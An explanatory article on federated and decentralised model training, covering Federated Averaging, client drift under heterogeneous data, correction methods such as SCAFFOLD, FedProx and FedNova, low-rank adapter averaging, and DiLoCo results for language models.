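# Emergent behaviour and failures in federated and decentralised model training

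## What are federated and decentralised training?

Federated and decentralised training use many machines, working mostly independently, to train one machine learning model. Each participant trains a copy of the model alone for a while, the participants combine their copies into one, and the cycle repeats. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google improves its phone keyboard, Gboard, this way while keeping the training data on people's phones, and how banks or hospitals that cannot pool their records could do the same. Since about 2024, startups have used related methods to train language models on computers on different continents, connected only by the internet.

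A participant's machine, or group of machines, is a *node*. (Writers on federated learning say "client", and the organisers of internet runs say "peer".) If one party collects and combines the nodes' results, that party is the *server*. In each *round*, the nodes take some training steps on their own, called *local steps*, and then exchange and combine their results.

### Ordinary training, in lock-step

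A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model assigned a low probability to the word that came next. The *gradient* has one number per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction, and the next step computes a new gradient from new examples. This repeats many thousands of times. Training can settle in a *local optimum*, a point from which every small step raises the loss, even though a better point may exist farther away.

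One chip is far too slow to train a large model. OpenAI reportedly used more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train GPT-3 (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *The Life of a Token*). The usual way to divide the work is data parallelism. Every GPU, or small group of GPUs, holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own batch of examples. An operation called all-reduce then averages the gradients, and every copy applies the same average. Because the copies start out identical, they stay identical. According to *The Big Send-off* (2025), a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has 4 gigabytes of gradients to average at each step.

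When a model does not fit on one GPU, engineers also split it into *pipeline stages*, which are blocks of consecutive layers, each on its own GPU. Each stage passes its results forward to the next and receives gradients back. Large runs typically combine the two methods, with several copies of each stage working in parallel (*Checkmate*, 2025).

When machines average their gradients at every step, they train a single model, however many take part. A thousand copies of the model do in effect what one machine would do with a batch a thousand times larger. But every machine has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. In strict lock-step, with no way to continue training when a chip failed, the run spent 18% of its time on useful work.

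Exchanging full gradients at every step is impractical over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take about 5,000 years at an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

### Federated Averaging

The solution is to communicate less often. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" and introduced its standard algorithm, Federated Averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) found that FedAvg was still the most widely used *aggregation rule*, the function that combines the nodes' updates into one update of the shared model.

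1. The server picks a random set of nodes, $S_t$, and sends each of them the current shared model, $w_t$.
2. Each chosen node $k$ splits its own $n_k$ examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, going through its data once or several times.
3. The node sends the resulting model, $w_{t+1}^k$, back to the server. The examples themselves never leave.
4. The server averages the models it receives, giving more weight to nodes with more data:

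$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen nodes hold. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently at 1. A node with 600 examples moves it to 2, and a node with 200 examples moves it to 0. The new shared value is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0 = 1.5. With millions of parameters, the average is almost always a model that no node has yet run on any example.

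This method gives the same result as lock-step training on the pooled data if every node takes exactly one step of size $\alpha$, using the gradient $g_k$ over all its data. Each node then holds $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \alpha g_k$, and the average of these models is $w_t$ minus $\alpha$ times the weighted average of the gradients, which is the lock-step update. The two methods differ from the second local step onward, because each node then computes its gradient at its own parameters. Averaging the models afterwards cannot recover the gradients the nodes would have computed at shared parameters.

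Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, rewrote the algorithm in a form that most later work uses. Let a node's *pseudo-gradient* be the shared model at the start of the round minus the node's model at the end of its local steps. The server's update is then

$$\Delta_k = w_t - w_{t+1}^k, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

and setting the server's step size $\eta$ to 1 gives FedAvg back. In the toy example the pseudo-gradients are −1 and +1, their weighted average is −0.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives 1.5 again. The gain is that the server can now treat the average as if it were a gradient and feed it to a more elaborate optimiser, for instance one with momentum. DiLoCo, a method for training language models across distant clusters, does exactly this. The "pseudo" is there, as *FDA-Opt* (2025) notes, because nobody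 computed the quantity by differentiating a loss. It is the sum of many small steps taken at different places, and it need not be the gradient of anything.

Doing more local work in each round can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. McMahan and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits distributed at random over 100 simulated nodes. The network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one gradient per round, but only 18 with the most local work they tried. When they sorted the data so that most nodes held examples of only two of the ten digits, the same change reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 173. One other setting took 1,000 rounds on the sorted data, about twice as many as the baseline.

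### Heterogeneous data

What changed between those two experiments was the spread of the data. Data are *heterogeneous*, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), when their distribution differs from node to node. In symbols, let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss of model $w$ on node $k$'s data. The run as a whole is trying to minimise

$$f(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

but during its local steps a node reduces only its own $F_k$. If somebody has dealt out the examples at random, each $F_k$ equals $f$ on average and the difference is mere noise. If not, $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily bad stand-in for $f$, and the nodes' models move towards different local optima, a movement known as *client drift*.

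Avent and colleagues classify the differences between nodes' data by what varies. The inputs may vary, as when people write the same words in different handwriting. Some labels may be more common on some nodes than on others, as with kangaroos, which appear mostly in photographs from Australia and from zoos. The same label can also cover inputs that look different, since a car parked outside in January is under snow in some states and not in others. The opposite case, where the same input deserves different labels on different nodes, is harder to deal with. Two people can finish the same half-typed sentence differently and both be right, so no single model can satisfy both. Nodes also differ in how much data they hold.

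Real collections mix all of these, but most experiments with artificial splits have varied only the labels, usually by sorting an existing dataset, as McMahan and colleagues did with the digits. In another test, they gave each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays its own node. FedAvg reached its target with 95 times fewer rounds than the baseline, compared with 13 times fewer when they shuffled the lines and divided them evenly. They guessed that a few roles with many lines made long local training worthwhile. So heterogeneity does not always slow training, and results on sorted digits may carry over poorly to phones.

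### Three arrangements

Three quite different arrangements use the same mathematics. They are best told apart by who holds the data, who coordinates the training and who owns the hardware.

In *federated learning on private data*, the participants own both the data and the machines, and a service provider runs the server. For phones, Avent and colleagues give typical figures of 50 to 5,000 devices per round, 500 to 10,000 rounds, and one to ten days per run. A phone may take part only when it is idle, charging and on free wi-fi, and most phones contribute once, if at all. Federations of institutions such as hospitals more often have 2 to 100 nodes, and nearly all of them take part in every round. Some deployments add *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the updates but not any individual update.

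In *one company's training across several sites*, the company holds the data and machines, controls the training run, and spreads it over multiple data centres, often because no single site can supply enough electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way.

In an *open run over the internet*, many parties lend hardware and the training data are usually public. An early example is the run that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter language model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) notes that INTELLECT-1's organisers admitted only approved participants, whereas its own run was *permissionless*, meaning that anyone could join without vetting. A node in an open run may hold only part of the model. In the run that trained Pluralis-8B, described in Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026), each node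 held one pipeline stage, and no participant ever had all the parameters.

| Arrangement | Trust | Data heterogeneity | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning on private data | Nodes rely on the server to run the rounds properly; the server has little means of checking a phone, while hospitals at least know one another | High, since each node's data come from one person or institution | The server sees updates but no data, and with secure aggregation only the sum of the updates |
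| One company, several sites | One owner controls every machine, so sabotage takes an insider or an intruder | Low, since the owner can shuffle the data | The owner can inspect everything; outsiders can see little beyond large data centres |
| Open run over the internet | Strangers work together, and somebody has to check their work | Low if nodes train on random shares of a public dataset, as instructed | Data, code and progress are often public; the people and machines behind the nodes may be unknown |

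"Decentralised" has more than one meaning. Kryś and colleagues use "distributed" for training with one coordinator and many sites, and "decentralised" for training on community hardware with no central coordinator, though they concede that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised. In the federated learning literature, "fully decentralised" means that there is no server and each node averages its model with those of its neighbours, a procedure called *gossip averaging*. A company could do this inside its own building, while a run open to strangers may still depend on one organisation's server.

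### Emergent behaviour and its sources

Behaviour is *emergent* when it belongs to the combined model, or to the run as a whole, and nobody could read it off any one node's training. (Writers on language models also use the word for abilities that appear as models grow, which is a separate matter.)

In a simple example, McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise digits, each on its own 600 examples, and averaged their parameters. When the networks started from different random parameters, the averaged model performed badly, although both original networks were decent. When they started from the same random parameters, the averaged model did better on the full dataset than either original. Inspecting one network's training alone would not have revealed which outcome to expect, because the outcome depended on whether the two networks shared a starting point. This is also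 why FedAvg sends every node the same model at the start of a round.

A whole training run can have such properties too. Phones qualify for training mostly at night, local time, so those taking part at any given hour are disproportionately from certain longitudes. The shared model therefore learns from a sample whose geography shifts during each day, even though every phone works correctly.

Those examples show the first of three sources of trouble, *honest disagreement*, in which every node computes correctly and the results still conflict. The second is *faults*, such as a phone dropping out, a bug garbling the inputs, or wrong labels. Avent and colleagues expect at least 5% of the phones in a round to fail or drop out. Plain FedAvg handles dropouts well enough, because the server averages whatever arrives, but a broken node that keeps sending numbers is a worse problem. The third source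 is *sabotage*. An attacker may corrupt the examples a node trains on (*data poisoning*) or alter the update before sending it (*model poisoning*). The aim may be to ruin the model or to plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs, such as labelling green cars as birds while everything else works normally.

Engineers often treat faults and sabotage together, using the term *Byzantine* for a node that may send anything at all, whether through malice or malfunction. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, which compares the parts of a computer system to generals camped around an enemy city. The generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The definition is deliberately pessimistic, since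 a defence that withstands arbitrary messages works whatever the cause of a wrong message.

In the Byzantine generals problem, all loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. With ordinary unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. In federated training, an honest server easily meets the first requirement by sending every node the same model. Lamport and colleagues did not formalise the second, because they would have had to define precisely what a bad plan is. In model training, the second requirement is hard to meet in practice because the server receives a list of numbers from each node, and an unusual list may come from a person with unusual data, a failing machine or a saboteur. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this ambiguity, using the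 skew that heterogeneous data introduce into honest updates. Avent and colleagues observe that a single attacker may be negligible among millions of phones but have enormous influence in a consortium of a few institutions.

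## Why can honest updates average to the wrong model?

Client drift begins with the second local step, as each node's model moves towards its own local optimum. When the server averages these models, the shared model moves towards the average of the nodes' optima, which usually differs from the optimum of the average loss that the run should find. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) showed in *SCAFFOLD* that drift persists even when every node takes part in every round and computes its gradients on all its data, so noise and missing nodes cannot be the cause.

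Drift slows training down. It can also change the model on which training settles, and a very small example is enough to show how.

### Two nodes and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $w$, and two nodes with equal amounts of data train it. Each node's loss is a parabola:

$$F_k(w) = \frac{a_k}{2}(w - c_k)^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the value of $w$ that minimises node $k$'s loss, and the curvature $a_k$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Node 1 has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and node 2 has $a = 5$ and $c = 10$. The average of the two losses is lowest where their gradients cancel, so $1 \cdot (w - 0) + 5 \cdot (w - 10) = 0$ and $w = 50/6 \approx 8.33$. This joint optimum is closer to 10 because an error of a given size adds five times as much loss at node 2.

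Let both nodes train with a learning rate (the size of a local step) of 0.1. One step changes $w$ by $-0.1\,a_k(w - c_k)$, which multiplies the distance between $w$ and $c_k$ by $r_k = 1 - 0.1\,a_k$. That factor is 0.9 for node 1 and 0.5 for node 2. After $K$ local steps from the shared value $w_t$, node $k$ holds

$$w_{t+1}^k = c_k + r_k^K (w_t - c_k)$$

and the server averages the two values. Training settles when the average equals the value the round started from, which happens when the two nodes' moves cancel:

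$$\sum_k (1 - r_k^K)(c_k - w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{\sum_k (1 - r_k^K)\, c_k}{\sum_k (1 - r_k^K)}$$

So the resting point is a weighted average of the two optima, with weights $1 - r_k^K$. With one local step, the weights are 0.1 and 0.5, the same 1:5 ratio as the curvatures, and training settles at 8.33. With ten local steps, the weights are about 0.651 and 0.999, and training settles at 6.05. With very many local steps, both nodes reach their own optima, so both weights are 1 and training settles at the midpoint, 5.

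| Local steps per round | Resting point | Average loss there | Share of the remaining distance covered per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.33 | 20.8 | 30% |
| 2 | 7.98 | 21.0 | 47% |
| 5 | 7.03 | 23.4 | 69% |
| 10 | 6.05 | 28.6 | 83% |
| Very many | 5.00 | 37.5 | 100% |

Node 2 nearly reaches its optimum in a few steps and then barely moves, while node 1 keeps moving toward its own. With the extra steps, the updates no longer reflect that errors increase the loss more at node 2. Both nodes have computed everything correctly, and more rounds will not help because the process has already converged.

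Pathak and Wainwright (2020) derived the general condition in *FedSplit*. At the true optimum, the nodes' gradients sum to zero when all are computed at that point. FedAvg with several local steps stops changing where the gradients along the nodes' separate paths sum to zero, which is generally a different point. The two points coincide if all the nodes share an optimum, but Pathak and Wainwright remark that there would then be little reason to train together. In the example, the bias also disappears if the two curvatures are equal, however far apart the optima are, because the weights are then equal too.

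A smaller learning rate also helps. With a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the model trained with ten local steps settles at 8.08. But smaller steps require more rounds, so improving accuracy this way slows training.

Drift can also speed up training. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) proves that, for quadratic losses like these, local training is equivalent to ordinary gradient descent on a different loss, which the paper derives exactly. With ten local steps, the two parabolas in the example have curvatures in the ratio 1:1.5 in this new loss, instead of 1:5. Training converges faster on the new loss, but to a less accurate point. Starting from $w = 0$, the run with ten local steps is closer to 8.33 for the first three rounds, and the run with one local step overtakes it in the fourth. Ten local steps are therefore the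 better choice for an operator who can run only three rounds. The exact equivalence holds only for quadratics, but the paper reports the same trade-off in experiments with more complicated losses.

### Unequal numbers of local steps

In a real run, unlike the example so far, nodes rarely take the same number of steps. If each node makes a fixed number of passes through its data, nodes with more data take more steps, and if each round lasts a fixed time, faster machines take more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, showed that a node's influence on the shared model grows with its number of steps. If node $k$ takes $\tau_k$ steps, FedAvg minimises an average in which node $k$ has weight proportional to $n_k \tau_k$, instead of the intended $n_k/n$. They called this mismatch *objective inconsistency*.

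In the two-node example, suppose that node 1 has faster hardware and takes ten steps in the time node 2 needs for one. With a very small learning rate, each node's weight in the resting point is close to $a_k\tau_k$, which is 10 for node 1 and 5 for node 2, so the model settles at 3.33. Shrinking the learning rate further does not remove the bias, because it comes from the ratio of the step counts. The bias towards node 1 is unintended, and arises even though the averaging formula has no term for hardware speed.

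When each node makes a fixed number of passes through its data, its number of steps is roughly proportional to $n_k$, so its effective weight grows with $n_k^2$. A node with three times as much data as another therefore counts nine times as much, when it should count only three times as much.

One remedy is to make every node take the same number of steps, which leaves fast machines idle while slow ones finish. Wang and colleagues proposed to divide each node's pseudo-gradient by its number of steps before averaging, and then scale the result back up:

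$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \tau_{\text{eff}} \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} \frac{\Delta_k}{\tau_k}, \qquad \tau_{\text{eff}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\tau_k$$

This method, FedNova, adds almost no overhead, because a node can do the division itself before sending its update. Wang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, split unevenly among 16 nodes. The nodes took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, FedAvg reached 60.7% accuracy and FedNova reached 66.3%. When the number of passes also varied at random from round to round, the gap widened to nine points, with FedAvg at 64.2% and FedNova at 73.2%.

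FedNova corrects only the weight each node's update gets in the average. If all nodes take ten steps, it is identical to FedAvg, and the two-node model still settles at 6.05.

### Extreme label skew

In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) did much to establish the worst-case loss of accuracy from drift in a neural network. They used three datasets with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, and recordings of spoken keywords. They divided each training set evenly among ten nodes in three ways, with every node receiving a random mixture, examples from two classes, or examples from a single class. For comparison, they trained the same small networks on the pooled data, with a batch ten times as large.

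| Training | Digits | Photographs | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 99.0% | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| FedAvg, random mixture | 99.1% | 82.6% | 86.6% |
| FedAvg, two classes per node | 97.2% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| FedAvg, one class per node | 87.7% | 32.8% | 31.8% |

Federated training can make an already accurate model worse. Zhao and colleagues started with a photograph classifier that had reached about 81% accuracy through ordinary training. When they continued training it with FedAvg on nodes that each held only one class of image, its accuracy fell to 62%.

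A node that holds only pictures of cats can reduce its loss by labelling everything "cat", so its local optimum is useless to everyone else. Very few real participants are in that position. Zhao and colleagues also varied the skew gradually, measuring it by adding up, over the ten classes, the gap between a class's share on the node and its share overall, which gives 0 for a perfect mixture and 1.8 for a single class. On the photographs, accuracy fell only from 81% to 78% as the skew rose to 1.08, and was still 74% at 1.44. Most of the drop came at the very end of the scale, where accuracy fell to 54% at 1.76 and 44% at 1.8.

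This steep drop suggested that giving every node a few examples of every class could help. Zhao and colleagues set aside a shared pool a tenth the size of the nodes' combined data, trained a starting model on it, and sent each node a random half of it. Accuracy on single-class nodes rose by about 30 percentage points. However, this method requires the operator to already have a representative sample of the data, and federated learning is often used because no one has such a sample.

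### SCAFFOLD and FedProx

If drift comes from each node following its own gradient, a node could correct its course if it knew how its gradient differed from everybody else's. In SCAFFOLD, each node keeps an estimate $v_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average $v$ of all these estimates. (Statisticians call such correction terms *control variates*.) Every local step then becomes

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\bigl(g_k(w) - v_k + v\bigr)$$

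where $g_k(w)$ is the node's gradient at its current parameters and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The node subtracts what is peculiar to itself and adds what is common to all. At the end of the round it updates $v_k$, usually by averaging the gradients it has just computed, and sends the server the change in $v_k$ along with the change in its model.

At the joint optimum of the two-node example, $w = 8.33$, node 1's gradient is +8.33 and node 2's is −8.33. Once the estimates reach these values, $v$ is 0 and the corrected gradient is zero at both nodes, so $w$ stays at 8.33 for any number of local steps. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal correction as the one that cancels each node's gradient at the shared optimum.

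Karimireddy and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten characters on 100 simulated nodes, a fifth of which took part in each round, and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. On data sorted by label, a baseline that computed one gradient per node per round needed 317 rounds. FedAvg needed 258 rounds with one pass through the local data, 428 with five and 711 with ten, so more local passes slowed it down. SCAFFOLD needed 77, 152 and 286 rounds for the same numbers of passes. When they shuffled a tenth of the data and sorted the rest, FedAvg needed 25 rounds with ten passes and SCAFFOLD needed 16, compared with 365 for the baseline.

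SCAFFOLD roughly doubles the traffic because each update carries a second list of numbers as long as the model. It also requires nodes to store $v_k$ from one round to the next. This suits a federation of hospitals better than phones, since most phones contribute once, if at all, and an estimate from a single visit soon goes out of date. When participation was reduced from 20% to 1% of the nodes per round in the SCAFFOLD experiment on sorted data, the number of rounds needed to reach a slightly lower accuracy target rose from 143 to 790.

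The correction may not be needed in every layer of a network. *On the effectiveness of partial variance reduction in federated learning* (2022) compared the nodes' copies of an image network layer by layer and found that they differed most in the deeper layers, especially the final one, which assigns the labels. An operator could save much of the traffic by correcting only those layers.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, needs no memory and no extra traffic. Each node adds a penalty for moving away from the model it received, and minimises

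$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

A larger $\mu$ reduces how far a node can drift. In the two-node example, if each node minimises this penalised loss exactly, $\mu = 1$ gives a resting point of 6.25 and each round covers two-thirds of the remaining distance. Raising $\mu$ to 100 moves the resting point to 8.28, very near the true optimum, but each round covers only 3% of the remaining distance. Limiting drift both reduces the bias and slows the run, and some bias remains for any finite $\mu$. Pathak and Wainwright proved that FedProx generally has the wrong resting point too.

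Li and colleagues reported that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous settings. That figure reflects two changes, because FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, whereas operators of FedAvg commonly discard it and lose whatever is distinctive about those devices' data. Other groups found less benefit. In the FedNova experiments on photographs, FedProx scored 60.4% and FedAvg 60.7%. In Karimireddy and colleagues' test on sorted data, FedProx had not reached the target after 1,000 rounds, though they fixed $\mu$ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning it might have helped.

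### Drift on real data

Theorists usually measure heterogeneity by *gradient dissimilarity*, the average squared difference between one node's gradient and the average gradient. The worst-case bounds grow with this quantity and predict that FedAvg will often do worse than averaging one gradient per node per round, yet FedAvg works well in many applications. Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) addressed this discrepancy in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, arguing that gradient dissimilarity is the wrong measure of heterogeneity.

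One objection to gradient dissimilarity is that it adds up the sizes of the nodes' deviations and ignores their directions. If two nodes drift equally far in opposite directions, both deviate but their average doesn't move. The proposed alternative is to start all the nodes at the true optimum, let them take their local steps, and measure how far the average moves. In the two-node example with ten steps, it moves from 8.33 to 6.45, so the deviations don't cancel. With equal curvatures, the average would not move at all, however dissimilar the gradients were.

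Wang and colleagues then measured this on two datasets already divided by person: handwritten characters grouped by writer, and posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow grouped by author. They first trained a model in the ordinary way to approximate the optimum. The average drift from that point stayed close to zero as they increased the number of local steps, while the conventional bound kept growing. Partway through a FedAvg run on the handwriting data, the bound was about ten times the measured bias. They also noted that SCAFFOLD, which should easily outperform FedAvg if drift is severe, had performed about as well as FedAvg in Reddi and colleagues' experiments on realistic datasets.

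Their theory explains when to expect such cancellation. Suppose the nodes see different inputs but the same rule connects inputs to labels, plus random noise. Each node's optimum then differs from the true one only because its sample is small, and for a linear model these differences average out as the number of nodes grows. Thousands of phone users writing the same language come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but four hospitals with different diagnostic habits do not, because the same scan may get different labels and there are too few nodes for the differences to cancel. Wang and colleagues accept that drift does harm on artificially sorted data. Where drift is large, they suggest training personalised models instead of looking for a better way to average.

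Missing the optimum of the training loss may also do little harm, because that optimum is only an estimate of the underlying parameters. In simulations with 25 nodes, *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) found that both methods missed the optimum but still recovered those parameters with little error.

For an operator, the number and kind of nodes matter more than any single measure of heterogeneity. The quantity that Wang and colleagues proposed is hard to check during a run because it requires a good approximation of the optimum in advance. Even if differences between honest updates cancel in a plain average, they make Byzantine nodes harder to exclude. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* that the tolerable share of Byzantine nodes falls below one half as honest gradients spread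 out.

### Averaging low-rank adapters

Federated fine-tuning of language models adds an error that does not depend on how long the nodes train. To save memory and network traffic, nodes usually freeze the model and train a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). For a frozen matrix $W$, the adapted model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ has 1,024 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 64, $B$ and $A$ together contain an eighth as many numbers as $W$.

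The obvious way to combine adapters is to average all the $B$s, average all the $A$s, and multiply. But the product of two averages is not the average of the products, as *PreLort* (2026) sets out. For two nodes with equal weight,

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2)}_{\text{correct average}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2)}_{\text{factor by factor}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 - B_2)(A_1 - A_2)$$

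In an example with single numbers in place of matrices, node 1 learns $B = 2$ and $A = 3$, and node 2 learns $B = -2$ and $A = -3$. Each node's update changes the weight by $BA = 6$. Averaging $B$ and $A$ separately gives 0 for both, so the combined model does not change, even though the two updates were identical.

Multiplying out the averages produces cross terms such as $B_1A_2$, which combine one node's $B$ with another's $A$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because they do not match any adaptation that a node could have learned. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds from round to round and degrades convergence.

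In *LEAN*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the order of the columns. Swapping two columns of $B$ and the matching rows of $A$ leaves the product unchanged, so two nodes can learn the same adapter from identical data but store its parts in different positions. Averaging then mixes unrelated parts. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a large image model to recognise flowers on ten nodes with mildly skewed data. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gave 12% accuracy. FLoRA, which multiplies each node's factors before averaging, reached 99%, about the same as training on pooled data. The researchers ran most of their tests once and did not tune the settings for each task, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

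The exact average of rank-$r$ adapters from $N$ nodes can have rank as high as $Nr$, so it no longer fits into a small adapter. In the example of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix and rank 64, with eight nodes, sending everyone's factors to every node takes as much traffic as sending the full matrix. The server could compress the average back to rank $r$, but the nodes would then start the next round from factors unlike the ones they had been optimising. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) tries to resolve this conflict. The error in the formula above is zero if all nodes share the same $B$. Some methods therefore freeze one factor and train only the other, or alternate between the two, but this means training only half the adapter at a time.

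Exact averaging does not correct client drift. Hu and colleagues tested FLoRA on the flower task with nodes finishing at different times. Its accuracy was 89% when the data was mildly skewed, but 4% when the skew was so heavy that most nodes held one or two classes. Their method, LEAN, avoids averaging during training. The server keeps a library of small adapter pieces, and each node takes a few at random, trains them and returns them, so every piece is trained on many nodes' data. LEAN reached 70% on the heavily skewed flower task, but only about 25% on a harder task of telling bird species apart.

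Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3 0.6B, to predict the products of chemical reactions, and LEAN again learned more than FLoRA for the same traffic. Because the reactions have no class labels to sort by, the researchers divided them among the nodes at random, so the comparison tested late updates but not drift.

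## What does infrequent synchronisation do to a model?

If all nodes are honest and draw on similar data, their local optima are nearly the same, and most client drift disappears. Even then, nodes that exchange results only every few hundred steps end up with different parameters than they would by synchronising at every step. Language models trained with infrequent synchronisation have scored about as well as those synchronised at every step, and some image classifiers have done better on new examples.

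### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method for language models is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). It is a variant of FedAvg that uses more elaborate optimisers for both the nodes and the shared model. One round goes as follows.

1. Every node copies the shared model, $w_t$.
2. Each node takes $K$ local steps on its own share of the data, with $K = 500$ in the main experiments. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets each parameter's step size from running averages of its recent gradients and their squares.
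3. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients into one, $\Delta_t$.
4. An outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, updates the shared model. It keeps a running total $m_t$ of past pseudo-gradients, in which older ones gradually fade:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + \Delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.7\,(\Delta_t + 0.9\,m_t)$$

5. The nodes receive $w_{t+1}$ and start again, keeping AdamW's running averages from the previous round.

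Momentum amplifies updates that point in the same direction from round to round. If $\Delta_t$ is the same in every round, the running total builds up to ten times the size of $\Delta_t$, and the shared model moves seven times as far per round as with plain averaging. If $\Delta_t$ reverses direction every round, the model moves only about as far as with plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues got poor results when they used plain averaging.

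The main DiLoCo experiment trained a language model with 150 million parameters on a large collection of web text. Performance was measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token (a word or piece of a word) as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. All the runs started from the same partly trained model. One node training alone reached a perplexity of 16.23. Eight nodes synchronising at every step reached 15.30, and eight nodes using DiLoCo reached 15.02 with the same data and computation but 500 times less communication.

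The lock-step run was a fairly weak baseline, though. Its batch was eight times the normal size, and training with large batches uses data less efficiently. A run with the normal batch size and eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with the same amount of computation, but took eight times as long.

Douillard and colleagues then made the exchanges rarer and less reliable. Going from 50 local steps per round to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. They also dropped each node's update at random with a probability of one half, and a node whose update was dropped continued from its own parameters until the next exchange. Perplexity spiked temporarily but ended only 2.1% higher, even though the nodes' texts differed by topic. Google DeepMind (2026) has since extended DiLoCo to separate "islands" of chips that exchange results without waiting for each other, so the rest keep training if hardware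 on one island fails.

### Results up to 10 billion parameters

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) examines how DiLoCo performs on larger models. The researchers fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the results of large training runs from smaller ones. They tuned the settings thoroughly for seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the formulas to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

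The nodes exchanged results every 30 steps. The researchers divided each batch among the nodes, so adding nodes did not add data. The table gives the loss of lock-step training at selected sizes and how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below it.

| Parameters | Lock-step loss | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
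| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo's results improved steadily relative to lock-step training, whatever the number of nodes. With two nodes, it overtook lock-step training at about the size the formulas predicted. With four nodes, the fitted curves cross at around 4 billion parameters, but DiLoCo's loss was still 0.3% higher than lock-step training's at 10 billion, about the same gap as at 2.4 billion. Runs at the two largest sizes used predicted settings instead of tuned ones, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The gap at 10 billion parameters is small, equivalent to about 0.6% in perplexity.

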